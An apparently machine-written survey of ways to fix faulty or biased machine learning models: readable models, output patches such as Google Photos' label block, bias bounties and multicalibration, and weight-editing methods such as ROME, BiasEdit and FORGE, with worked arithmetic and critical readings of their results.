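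Readable models are much harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin proposes a neural network that picks out typical parts of its training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and classifies a new picture by adding up its similarities to those parts. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were built from, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that image models have readable alternatives too. But these alternatives are only partly readable, because a neural network still computes the similarities. A user can see which parts the model matched, but not why it scored them as similar.

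INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report of a talk by Rudin, describes her team's study of an opaque model that predicts breast cancer years ahead from mammograms. The team found that the model relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast. They built a much simpler model around this sign, and it performed nearly as well. The strict rule does not apply here, because it requires performance to be the same. The case also does not fit neatly into Rudin's division between noisy problems and vision, since the input is an image but the outcome is uncertain.

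Interpretable alternatives are even more limited for free text. In AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin said that researchers have "no idea" how to make large language models interpretable, because they don't know what that would mean. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes setting, before training, which concepts a model has and how to calculate their influence on an output. This gives people something stable to inspect, but they can check far less than in a points score, where they can check every term.

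Large models of a readable type can also become unreadable. Rudin accepts this, citing psychological research that people can handle about seven items at once, and criticises older methods that produce 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. Her remedy is to penalise length during training, by choosing the model that minimises:

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of conditions)

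If λ is 0.01, a condition stays in the model only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. This can hurt small groups. If 0.5 percent of patients have a rare disease, a condition that applies only to them can reduce the error by at most half a percentage point, so the training procedure will leave it out even if the model is wrong about all of them. Someone who notices can add the condition by hand.

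### Whether people notice the faults

Readability helps only if people recognise faults, and the experimental evidence on related tools is mixed. In *EXMOS* (2024), healthcare experts tried to improve a prediction model by changing its training data. Among those who saw explanations of both the data and the model, 88.8 percent made it more accurate. Explanations of which features mattered most to the model were not enough, because the experts relied on their own medical knowledge instead. One participant saw that accuracy had risen but did not understand why.

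The experiment tested explanations, so it is only indirect evidence about readable models. It also measured success by accuracy, and an expert who removed the asthma pattern from the pneumonia data would probably have made the model look less accurate. The pneumonia doctors recognised the problem once they saw the rule, but one success does not show how many similar patterns doctors would miss.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

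Some critics doubt that reading a model is the right way to find its faults. In *Predictive Models Are Never Clean*, Recht (2026) argues that almost everything people want to interpret lies in the data and the training goal, and compares studying a network's weights to reading the bits of a zip file to understand a book. Recht holds that better understanding requires new data, especially from experiments. Recht's argument is right about the pneumonia records, but Caruana also locates the faults in the data and uses readable models to find them.

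Recht and Rudin disagree more sharply about accuracy. Recht considers it settled that neural networks predict better, and says anyone would now use one for a list of Breiman's forecasting problems. The list includes ozone levels and traffic breakdowns, which Rudin classes as noisy problems where simple models should do as well. Recht's post reports the prevailing opinion, including that of a graduate class, but doesn't compare models, so it gives little reason to reject Rudin's claim.

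Caruana (2024), in *The Unexpected Success of GlassBox Learning with Tabular Data*, says that readable models are easier to correct than opaque ones and do not appear to be less accurate, though he limits the claim about accuracy to tabular data.

Rudin still sees no justification for choosing opaque models by default when outcomes are uncertain and readable models do just as well. She told AIhub that opaque models are generally fine where mistakes matter little, or where a person can check and correct the output, such as when software outlines organs in a medical scan. A judge deciding on bail cannot check a forecast of reoffending in this way.

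## Correcting the outputs and leaving the model alone

The owner of an opaque model can correct its outputs without knowing how it produces them. The correction can be as simple as a banned word or as complex as a second model that takes over for some cases. The fault stays in the original model, so the correction works only if it catches every case in which the fault would affect somebody.

### Withdrawing an answer

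Google Photos, an app that sorts people's pictures by what it recognises in them, came out in May 2015. It soon grouped photos of Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer, and a Black friend under the heading "Gorillas", according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Google apologised and stopped using the label. An executive also promised longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces, in a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023).

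The stopgap lasted for years. In 2018 Google confirmed to Wired that it still blocked the word "gorilla" and now blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" as well (article reprinted by the AI Incident Database). Reporters tested the app on 44 images for The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the images included all of them. A Google spokesman said the benefit of labelling apes did not outweigh the risk of harm.

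The block was a completely reliable patch, since nobody could receive the label again. Users also lost little, because few people need an app to find gorillas. But the block didn't address the cause. Two former employees told The New York Times that Google had trained the system on too few photos of Black people. Years later, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and the company fixed the problem before release. This suggests that blocking a word in one product did little to prevent the same kind of error in another, though it doesn't show that the Photos model was still faulty, because the camera was a different product.

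The block also hid any improvement in the model. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a tool that searches the web with photos, it did not name the animal but returned pictures of other gorillas. Google may well have had a model that could tell apes from people by then, but outsiders could not check this through a search that returned nothing. Today's app may behave differently, since *9 fun questions to try asking Google Photos* (McHugh-Johnson, 2026) describes a search feature that runs on Google's newer Gemini models.

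Withdrawing an answer suits high-stakes decisions only if someone else can make them. The pneumonia team could have blocked the network's score for every patient with asthma and left those patients to their doctors. That would have been a sensible patch for asthma, though the network would have been no help to the hospital with those patients.

### Different thresholds for different groups

Many models produce a score, and the owner turns it into a decision with a threshold. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, correct bias by giving each group its own threshold. Suppose a bank lends to everyone who scores above 600. Among people who would repay, 80 percent of group A clear that mark but only 60 percent of group B. The bank lowers the threshold for group B until 80 percent of its good borrowers clear it too. The decisions then satisfy what Hardt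 and colleagues call equal opportunity:

share approved among those in A who would repay = share approved among those in B who would repay

A stricter condition, equalised odds, also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. To meet it, the bank may have to approve people in a certain range of scores by lottery.

The method works on any score, no matter how opaque. The owner needs past scores, outcomes and group membership to set the thresholds, but only a person's score and group to apply them. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991, however, forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A hiring model's score is arguably such a test, so an employer who corrects the bias this way could be breaking the law. A hospital that admits asthmatics at a lower risk score is much less likely to break the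 law, because asthma is a medical reason to treat a patient differently.

Separate thresholds also leave the ranking within each group unchanged. If the score is worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones in group B, lowering that group's threshold approves more of both. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018) proved that there is no general way to turn a calibrated score into decisions so that an approval is equally likely to be correct in every group. A score is calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the people it gives an 80 percent chance of repaying do repay.

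### Patching one subgroup at a time

Software companies pay outsiders who report security bugs. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) applies this idea to models, with a procedure that checks each report and installs the correction automatically. A person reporting a problem submits a rule g that decides whether any given case belongs to a subgroup, and a model h that does better than the current model on that subgroup.

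Finders must submit a rule that defines the subgroup, because otherwise they could cherry-pick unlucky cases that have nothing in common. They must also supply a model that does better on that subgroup, because otherwise they could claim a reward for one such as blurry photographs, on which no model does well. Bias here means that the current model does worse on a subgroup than another model could. A group can therefore still have far more errors than others after every patch, if nobody can predict its outcomes any better.

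The update is simple:

new model = h for cases in g, and the old model for all other cases

Let μ be the share of cases that belong to g. Loss is the average penalty for wrong predictions, between 0 and 1, and in the examples below it is just the share of cases the model gets wrong. Let Δ be the old model's loss on g minus h's loss on g. Then:

old loss = μ × (old model's loss on g) + (1 − μ) × (old model's loss outside g)

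new loss = μ × (h's loss on g) + (1 − μ) × (old model's loss outside g)

The terms for cases outside g are identical, so they cancel when one subtracts the second line from the first, which leaves:

old loss − new loss = μ × Δ

If the subgroup's share is at least μ and the correction lowers its loss by at least Δ, the overall loss falls by at least μΔ. Correcting the subgroup cannot reduce overall accuracy, whereas methods that force groups to have equal error rates often reduce it.

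This also limits the number of patches. Suppose the owner accepts only patches with a gain of at least ε. Loss cannot fall below zero, so:

number of patches ≤ (initial loss) / ε

For example, suppose a subgroup is 5 percent of all patients (μ = 0.05) and h reduces the subgroup's error rate by 20 percentage points (Δ = 0.2). The gain is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. In a hospital with 10,000 patients, the subgroup has 500 members, and the patch reduces the number of wrong predictions by 100. If the model was initially wrong about 1,500 patients, its loss was 0.15, so at most 15 patches of this size are possible. An owner who pays finders in proportion to the gain can therefore calculate the maximum bill in advance.

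Globus-Harris and colleagues also prove that a suitable pair of g and h exists whenever a model is not Bayes optimal, meaning it is less accurate than its inputs allow. So if valid submissions stop, either the model is within ε of the best possible, or better models exist for some subgroups and nobody has found them. The model's owner cannot tell which of these has happened.

Small groups do badly under this rule, as they do under Rudin's penalty on long models. With ε at 0.01, no patch for a disease that affects 0.5 percent of patients can qualify. Paying finders in proportion to the gain also discourages them from looking for errors in small groups. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, describe similar criticism of Twitter's 2021 contest for finding bias in its image-cropping tool. The contest gave more points for harms that affected more people, which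 critics said discouraged work on small groups such as trans people.

### When subgroups overlap

The proof covers the newest subgroup and the population as a whole, but not the subgroups that earlier patches helped. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma, 300 are over 65, and 40 are in both groups. The owner first installs a patch for asthmatics and then one for patients over 65. The second patch replaces the first for the 40 asthmatics over 65, and it handles asthma poorly.

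| Wrong predictions | Younger asthmatics (60) | Older asthmatics (40) | Older patients without asthma (260) | All asthmatics (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the asthma patch | 6 | 4 | 60 | 10 |
| After the age patch | 6 | 16 | 26 | 22 |
| After the repair | 6 | 4 | 26 | 10 |

The age patch removes 22 errors overall, so the owner accepts it, but errors among asthmatics more than double. Globus-Harris and colleagues compare the new model with every earlier version on every subgroup that has had a patch. If an earlier version did sufficiently better on asthmatics, their procedure adds a test at the front of the model that sends all asthmatics to that version. This may not be the original asthma model, because another patch may have improved the results for asthmatics before the age patch was added.

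The result is a pointer decision list. A new case is checked against the subgroup for each patch, starting with the most recent. At the first match, the case either goes to the model for that subgroup or follows a pointer to an earlier point in the list, then continues from there as if the later patches did not exist. With pointers, the owner does not have to store copies of old versions. A repair can harm a third subgroup, which then needs its own repair, but the repairs must eventually end because each one must also reduce the overall loss and so counts toward the same maximum number of patches.

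The protection is approximate. For any subgroup that has received a patch, the theorem guarantees:

loss on the subgroup now ≤ (lowest loss that any earlier version had on it) + ε/μ

For the subgroup with μ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the last term is 0.2, which is as large as the whole improvement from its patch. In the worst case, later patches could therefore undo that improvement without violating the guarantee. The guarantee protects larger subgroups better, but it does not cover subgroups that nobody has submitted.

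### The cost of checking submissions

So far μ and Δ have been exact, but an owner can only estimate them on a holdout set. The procedure accepts a submission if its measured gain is at least ¾ε. If the measurement is within ¼ε of the truth, every accepted patch has a real gain of at least ½ε, and every patch with a real gain above ε is accepted. Since real gains may now be as small as ½ε, the maximum number of patches in the example rises from 15 to 30.

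For one submission that the finder chose without any information about the holdout set, this many cases are sufficient:

n = 32 × ln(2/δ) / ε²

Here δ is the acceptable probability that the measurement is too far off. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, n is about 1.2 million.

A real contest needs many more, because finders learn from the answers. Each acceptance or rejection reveals something about the holdout set, and a finder who submits often enough can end up fitting its accidents. The proof therefore has to cover every submission that could follow from every possible sequence of answers. For U submissions, with ε no more than about 0.03, a sufficient size is:

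n = 65 × ln(2U/δ) / ε³

With 1,000 submissions and the same ε and δ, this comes to about 689 million cases, roughly twice the population of the United States. No hospital has a holdout set that large. The number is so high mainly because the calculation divides by ε three times. Raising the number of submissions to a million would increase it only to about 1.1 billion. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention that adding noise to the answers would reduce the number of cases by a factor of √(1/ε), which is 10 here, but that still leaves about 69 million.

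These sizes are sufficient for a worst-case guarantee, and much smaller sets may work well in practice. But an owner with a normal amount of data is then relying on experience with the method rather than on the theorem.

### Experiments with census data

Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the procedure on 2018 census records from four American states. The largest task was predicting employment from 196,966 records in New York, and the smallest was predicting income from 21,918 records in Oregon. They held out 20 percent of each dataset for checking. The starting model was deliberately poor and based each prediction on a single question about the person. They then submitted 11 demographic groups one after another, each with a decision tree trained on that group alone.

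After a group was patched, its error on the checking data never rose, and it usually fell further as later patches were added. This was partly by design, since the procedure used the same data to decide on patches and repairs. Repairs were common, so overlap between groups is a problem in practice as well as in theory.

Two results are less encouraging. In Oregon, patches for young and middle-aged people noticeably increased the error for Native Americans before their own patch had been applied. In New York, the researchers submitted the groups in two different orders. The final overall error differed by only 0.0004, but the error for Black people differed by 6.5 percentage points. An owner who runs the process once would not learn that another order might have served a group better.

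The same paper describes a trial with 83 students in 36 teams at the University of Pennsylvania. The teams could search for subgroups however they liked, and those that combined their own judgement with automated search did best. One of the most successful teams made 15 patches, five of which appear here:

| Patch | Share of records | Group's error before | Group's error after | Overall error after |
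|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: men | 0.5238 | 0.2866 | 0.1734 | 0.2203 |
| 2: women | 0.4762 | 0.2719 | 0.1658 | 0.1698 |
| 3: non-white people aged 17 to 24 | 0.0526 | 0.0447 | 0.0414 | 0.1696 |
| 6: people over 62 | 0.1193 | 0.2322 | 0.2291 | 0.1686 |
| 15: cases picked out by a model of the remaining errors | 0.0009 | 0.5600 | 0.3200 | 0.1668 |

The overall error started at 0.2796, and the first two patches account for 97 percent of the improvement. Those patches covered men and women, who together make up the entire dataset, so the original model no longer made any predictions and the team had in effect replaced it. The other 13 patches reduced the overall error by 0.003 in total. Some of that may be luck, because the trial left out the protection against overfitting to the holdout set.

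A later competition started from a much better model. In *Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024), 139 students in 45 teams tried to improve a shared model that predicted incomes in the southern United States, using a dataset of about 486,000 records. The teams submitted 6,914 pairs, almost half of them from one team that had automated its search. Only 20 patches were added to the shared model. Its final mean squared error was 17,010.49, against 17,012.32 for the best model built by a single team, a difference of about 0.01 percent.

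Average error may understate how much such patches help particular groups. Some later submissions in that competition were meant for everyone and reduced the overall error, but each made the results worse for an earlier subgroup and triggered repairs. In an ordinary contest for the most accurate model, that harm would have gone unrepaired. Still, neither student event gives much reason to expect large gains from patching a model that is already good.

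Companies have hardly tried bounties of any kind. Kucenko and colleagues searched for programmes up to late 2024 and found five, with prize pools between $7,000 and $24,000. Twitter was the only company to run one on its own tool, a tool it had already partly withdrawn. By their account, none of the five programmes installed corrections automatically.

### Multicalibration

A related method, multicalibration, adjusts a model's probabilities without needing anyone to submit a better model. It aims to make the model calibrated overall and within each of many overlapping subgroups. Suppose a model gives some asthmatics a 10 percent risk of dying and 15 percent of them die. The method raises the predicted risk for asthmatics with that score by five points. Correcting one subgroup can worsen calibration in another, so the procedure repeats until the remaining discrepancies are small.

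Globus-Harris and colleagues took their idea of improving subgroups without a trade-off from this literature, but bounties and multicalibration correct different things. A multicalibrated model can give everyone in a subgroup the same probability, which is right on average but doesn't distinguish between members. A bounty would reward someone who could distinguish between them. Multicalibration can also conflict with group thresholds. Hardt and colleagues cite a proof that a score calibrated within each group does not, in general, satisfy equalised odds.

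Multicalibration has been used much more in practice than bounties. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta has applied to hundreds of models. Earlier methods required engineers to list the subgroups to protect, and many engineers did not know which to choose. MCGrad needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It trains decision trees on those features and the model's score to find combinations where the score is too high or too low. It then adds the trees' correction to the score and repeats the process, stopping when a round fails to improve predictions on held-out data.

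On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced a simple starting model's miscalibration by 56 percent on average, measured by the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any subgroup. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) develops this measure and illustrates it on census data. Engineers at Meta compared MCGrad in live use with a standard correction that ignores subgroups, and MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of 27 models. In an offline test on 120 other models, it reduced overall calibration error for 86 percent.

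These results show that a company can patch outputs on a large scale, in most cases without making predictions worse. They are weaker evidence about bias, because the figures from Meta's own models measure overall performance, not results for subgroups. The method also failed for some models. In a second round of tests on 65 models, calibration error rose by at least 26 percent for the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues traced most of a sample of first-round failures to mistakes by engineers, such as testing a model on a different population from the one it was trained on. They also warn that the correction can do harm if the population changes after training.

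MCGrad's correction is itself hard to read. The default setting is 94 trees per round, and one of the public datasets took 35 rounds, for a total of over 3,000 trees. Using it leaves the original model alone but adds a second opaque model. A single threshold or a patch for one named subgroup is much easier to inspect.

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) extends the method to data with incomplete labels, such as records that identify some positive cases and leave the rest unlabelled. It estimates the discrepancy for each subgroup and range of scores from these records, then corrects the largest one. This could help a hospital that knows the outcomes of only some of its patients.

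### Faults in the data

Bounties and multicalibration both evaluate patches using recorded cases. Globus-Harris and colleagues describe two resulting limits. If the data contain only unrepresentative members of a group, a model may look accurate for the group but be wrong about most of its members. If the data lack the features that matter for a group, nobody can submit a better model for it, although one would be possible with better data. They suggest that a bounty could at least expose some of these problems, since a group whose error stays high despite many attempts to reduce it probably needs new data.

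A third limit is that the procedure can do harm when labels are wrong or misleading. If the pneumonia team had run a bounty on its network, a doctor might have submitted asthmatics as the subgroup, with a model that rates them as high-risk. Most asthmatics in the holdout set survived because they received intensive care, so the doctor's model would have made more errors than the network, and the procedure would have rejected it.

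Suppose the hospital raises the scores of all asthmatics by hand and then opens the bounty. Someone submits asthmatics as the subgroup and the original network as the better model. The original network does predict better for them on the holdout set, so the procedure accepts it, pays the finder and restores the fault. Multicalibration would also lower the scores again, because asthmatics die less often than the corrected model predicts. To prevent this, the hospital would have to exempt asthmatics from automatic patches or change the outcomes that the patches are meant to predict, which is a matter for retraining. The team also had no persistently high error to prompt them to collect better data, because the network's measured performance on asthmatics was good.

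## Editing the weights

Correcting a model's outputs leaves the fault in the model. Editing its weights changes the numbers that produce the wrong answer, so the model needs no separate rule to catch it. But an owner can describe the fault to an editing method only through examples, and the edited model can get every example right and still make the same mistake in other cases. An edited pneumonia network might rate every asthmatic in the hospital's records as high-risk and still rate a new asthmatic patient as low-risk.

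Most editing methods come from research on changing facts in language models, where it is easiest to see what an edit does.

### The rank-one edit

Kevin Meng and three co-authors introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes a list of activations for each token through many layers. Each layer contains a small network whose last step multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights, W. ROME treats this matrix as a memory. The list of numbers going in is a key k, and the list coming out is a value v:

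W k = v

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to another type of language model and traces this view of a matrix back to work from 1972.

Researchers usually test such methods by inserting false facts, since the model cannot have known those beforehand. One benchmark moves the origins of Spike Hughes, a musician, from London to Philadelphia. ROME does this in four steps:

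1. It picks a layer. Experiments that disturb a model's activations and then restore them one at a time suggest that early and middle layers matter most for recalling facts, according to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024).
2. It records the key k* that reaches the matrix when the model reads the last token of "Spike Hughes".
3. It searches for a value v* that would make the model answer "Philadelphia".
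4. It adds a matrix Δ to the weights so that (W + Δ) k* = v*.

Infinitely many matrices satisfy the last step, and ROME chooses the one that least changes the outputs for typical keys. Let r = v* − W k* be the correction required in the output for k*. ROME then finds the weight change Δ that minimises the average of |Δk|² over keys from ordinary text, subject to Δk* = r.

Let C be the average of k kᵀ over those keys, which measures how common each direction is. For a single row d of Δ, the average disturbance is d C dᵀ, and the condition is that d k* equals the matching entry of r. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier m for the condition, gives 2C dᵀ = m k*. So dᵀ is a multiple of C⁻¹k*, and the condition determines which multiple. Putting the rows together gives:

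Δ = r (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

This is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. The formula also gives the effect on any other key k:

change in output = s × r, where s = (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

Every input therefore receives the same correction, scaled by how closely its key resembles k*.

A case with two numbers shows what this means. Let W be the identity, which returns every key unchanged, and let keys be equally common in all directions, so that C drops out. The owner wants to move key (1, 0) to the value (0, 1). The correction r is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It maps any key (a, b) to (0, a + b):

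| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The first row is the edit. The second key is at right angles to the first, so its output doesn't change. The third key resembles the first with s = 0.6, so its output shifts by 0.6 × (−1, 1), an unintended change.

When some directions are more common than others, C shifts some of the damage from common keys to rare ones. Suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8) has nine times the weight of the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). Then s falls from 0.6 to about 0.10 for the common key, but rises from 0.8 to about 1.18 for the rare one. This could be a drawback when correcting bias, because text about a small group may produce keys that are rare in the sample used to estimate C.

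MEMIT, a successor to ROME, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, give its formula for one layer. If the columns of K are the new keys and the columns of R are the corrections they need, then:

Δ = R Kᵀ (λC + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

The number λ sets how strongly the method preserves old associations. In the two-number case with λ = 1 and C equal to the identity, key (1, 0) would map to (0.5, 0.5), halfway to its target. MEMIT therefore gives up some accuracy on the new fact to disturb other associations less.

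Meng and his co-authors meant ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge. They note that its edits work in only one direction. Changing "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" does not change "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so correcting both takes two edits. They did not investigate other kinds of learned belief, such as logical or numerical knowledge.

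### Why a bias is harder to specify than a fact

Unlike a fact, a bias usually has no single old answer to replace with a new one. For example, a model might complete the sentence "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" with "soft" or "determined". The fault is that the model gives one word a much higher probability than the other, so an owner who wants to remove the stereotype would not want to ban either word.

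In *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found it unclear what a bias edit should target. They targeted everything after the subject of the sentence, about ten tokens, whereas a factual edit typically targets one or two. They counted an edit as successful if it made the less stereotyped sentence more likely than the more stereotyped one. Other researchers want the two sentences to be equally likely. These goals conflict because a model that always preferred the less stereotyped sentence would fully meet the first standard but be thoroughly biased in the opposite direction by the second.

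The target of an edit is sometimes clearer when a model makes decisions about people. An employer could require that a hiring model give an application the same score under a man's name and a woman's. But the edit could meet that requirement by raising the women's scores, lowering the men's or doing some of both, and the employer would hire different people in each case. The pairs of applications don't determine which edit to make, so somebody has to choose.

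Some faults do have a definite correct state to restore. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave image models faults that occur when software moves between systems, such as a table of weights stored with its axes in the wrong order. An AI agent that could read the weights and run the model a limited number of times repaired 123 of 162 broken models and left all 21 intact ones alone. The researchers could measure each repair because they had kept the unbroken model, but nobody has an unbiased copy of a biased model to compare against.

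An owner can reward good behaviour instead of naming a target. *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* (Malik, 2026) starts with a classifier of toxic comments that had learned to associate words such as "black" with toxicity. A second program adjusted the classifier's last layer by trial and error and was rewarded for accuracy on both ordinary comments and a test set designed to expose the bias. Accuracy on the bias test rose from 54.5 to 62.2 percent, while accuracy on ordinary comments fell from 79.7 to 74.9 percent. The edited classifier still got more than a third of the bias test wrong, and the method required having that test set in advance.

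### BiasEdit

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, define the target as equality. They train small editor networks that receive information about how the language model treats a batch of sentence pairs and return changes to a few of its weight matrices. The first part of the training goal is:

debiasing loss = KL(stereotyped ‖ anti-stereotyped) + KL(anti-stereotyped ‖ stereotyped)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical, and its value can change with the order in which they are compared. If a model splits its probability 80–20 between two words in one context and 50–50 in another, the divergence is about 0.19 in one direction and 0.22 in the other. The loss adds both, giving about 0.42, so the order of the two sentences doesn't affect it.

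An editor could reduce this loss to zero by making the model equally bad at everything. Xu and colleagues therefore add a retention loss, which penalises any change in how the model treats meaningless sentences such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys". The editors minimise:

total loss = debiasing loss + λ × retention loss

The test of BiasEdit used sentences from StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes about gender, race, religion and occupation. The stereotype score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one, so the ideal is 50. The language score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives a meaningful sentence a higher probability than a meaningless one, and editing should not change it.

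| Model | Gender stereotype score | Race stereotype score | Religion stereotype score | Change in language score (gender, race, religion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6 → 49.4 | 61.6 → 56.3 | 62.6 → 53.6 | −8.8, −5.1, −1.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3 → 48.6 | 64.2 → 55.9 | 62.4 → 47.4 | −4.8, −4.4, −5.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2 → 46.2 | 65.0 → 51.5 | 56.1 → 50.4 | −8.8, −8.6, 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 → 49.2 | 65.0 → 53.5 | 60.9 → 51.1 | −13.4, −11.8, −10.0 |

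In most comparisons, editing moved the stereotype scores much closer to 50 than four older methods did. On Llama 3, the best of those older methods reduced the gender score only to 65.5. Llama 3's language score fell by 10 to 13 points, which is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' description of the effect on language ability as little or none. The retention loss clearly helped, since without it GPT-2's language score fell by 52 to 62 points.

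These scores are weaker evidence of a corrected fault than they look, because the edited model had in effect been adjusted to the sentences in its own test. The editors had trained on different sentences with different descriptive words, so they had learned something general about how to edit, but they calculated each edit from batches of the test sentences. A model could also score 50 without treating each pair equally, if it strongly favored the stereotype in half the pairs and disfavored it just as strongly in the other half.

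A better test is whether the correction holds when the wording changes. Xu and colleagues replaced the descriptive words with synonyms and measured the scores again. In eight of twelve combinations of model and bias, the edited model's score was closer to 50 than the original's, and in one there was no change. Gemma's gender score got very slightly worse. Mistral got clearly worse on two of its three biases, going from 48.2 to 58.2 on gender and from 53.5 to 58.2 on religion.

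Before any editing, Llama 3 preferred the gender stereotype in 72 percent of the original pairs but in only 45 percent of the pairs with synonyms. The gender score therefore seems to have depended heavily on particular words. An edit that brings such a score to 50 may have corrected little beyond the model's treatment of those words.

Earlier results were worse. Yan and colleagues used ROME to correct Llama 2 one biased sentence at a time. After the edit, the less stereotyped sentence was more likely than the biased one in 95.8 percent of cases, and more likely than every paraphrase of the biased one in 94.6 percent. But all paraphrases of the less stereotyped sentence were more likely than all paraphrases of the biased one in only 4.95 percent of cases. The edit had raised the probability of one specific wording but had barely raised the probability of other ways of saying the same thing.

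That last test is strict, because with three paraphrases on each side, a single loss in nine comparisons counts as failure. The figure shows that we can infer very little from success on the edited sentence about success on equivalent sentences, which is what matters to someone affected by the model. It does not show that 95 percent of paraphrases stayed biased.

### Repairing one word at a time

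Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, turn a bias into something like a factual edit by finding the word where the model goes wrong. They study models that write more toxic text after prompts about some groups than after prompts about others. For each faulty prompt, FORGE does the following:

1. It lets the model write a continuation, and a separate toxicity classifier scores the text after each token until the score passes a threshold.
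2. It removes each of the last five tokens in turn. The one whose removal lowers the score most is the token to repair.
3. It tries the model's 30 most likely alternatives in that position and sorts them into toxic and acceptable ones.
4. It edits the weights so that the likeliest acceptable token beats the main toxic ones by a set margin.
5. It has the model write the whole continuation again, and cancels the edit if the text has become noticeably more toxic.

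One version of FORGE edits the model's last matrix, which multiplies the final activations h to give every token in the vocabulary a score. If w(a) is the row for the acceptable token and w(t) the row for a toxic one, the requirement is:

(w(a) − w(t)) · h ≥ margin

For fixed activations, this is a linear condition on the weights, so a solver can satisfy it exactly. Similar conditions keep the model's top choices unchanged for neutral prompts and earlier repairs. A solution proves that the model prefers the acceptable token in that position. A second version adapts a factual editing method to edit middle layers, but does not provide this proof.

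The proof covers only the prompts used in the repair. For other prompts, the evidence is experimental but encouraging. Hsu and colleagues repaired five models with a few dozen prompts each and tested them on 1,886 others. Measured bias fell by 70 to 99.5 percent, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by at most about 20 percent. On GPT-2, only nine of the 42 prompts needed a repair, and the version of the method with proofs still reduced bias by 72 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts either reduced bias less reliably or ruined the model's language.

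The measure of bias makes this result look better than it is. It adds up how far each group's average toxicity is from the average for all groups. For example, if two groups average 0.20 and 0.10, each is 0.05 from the overall average, so the bias is 0.10. A repair that cuts all toxicity by 90 percent leaves the groups at 0.02 and 0.01 and the bias at 0.01. Bias has also fallen by 90 percent, but prompts about the first group still produce twice as much toxicity as prompts about the second.

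Something like this happened in many of the experiments. Average toxicity fell by 70 to 94 percent, and in three of the ten combinations of model and version it fell by a larger percentage than bias did. Only the second version on the two Llama models removed most of the relative difference between groups. These results mostly show that a few repairs can reduce toxicity in general, rather than make a model treat groups alike. Less toxic text is still valuable, and the small remaining differences may do little harm. But a hiring model has to score everyone, so its owner could not reduce a gap between groups by making all the scores smaller.

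### Switching off neurons

Pruning is a cruder kind of edit. It sets all the weights of some units in a network, often called neurons, to zero. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, look for neurons to prune with pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "The old neighbor knocked on the door" and the same sentence with "young". For each neuron they calculate:

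bias score = average over pairs of |mean activation for the first prompt − mean activation for the second|

They then switched off the neurons with the highest scores in three small language models and measured bias with multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.2 1B kept an average of 99.5 percent of its performance on tests of general ability when they switched off at most 40 neurons, less than 0.031 percent of the neurons of this type. Bias fell in some cases and rose in others, and sometimes the direction reversed as they switched off more neurons.

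This is because the vertical bars in the formula discard the sign of each difference, so a neuron can score high whether it increases the bias or reduces it. Suppose three neurons contribute +0.5, −0.4 and −0.3 to a model's bias, and the rest contribute +0.6 together, for a total of +0.4. Switching off the first neuron brings the total to −0.1, a slight bias in the opposite direction. Switching off the second as well brings it to +0.3, and switching off all three brings it to +0.6, a larger bias than the model had at the start.

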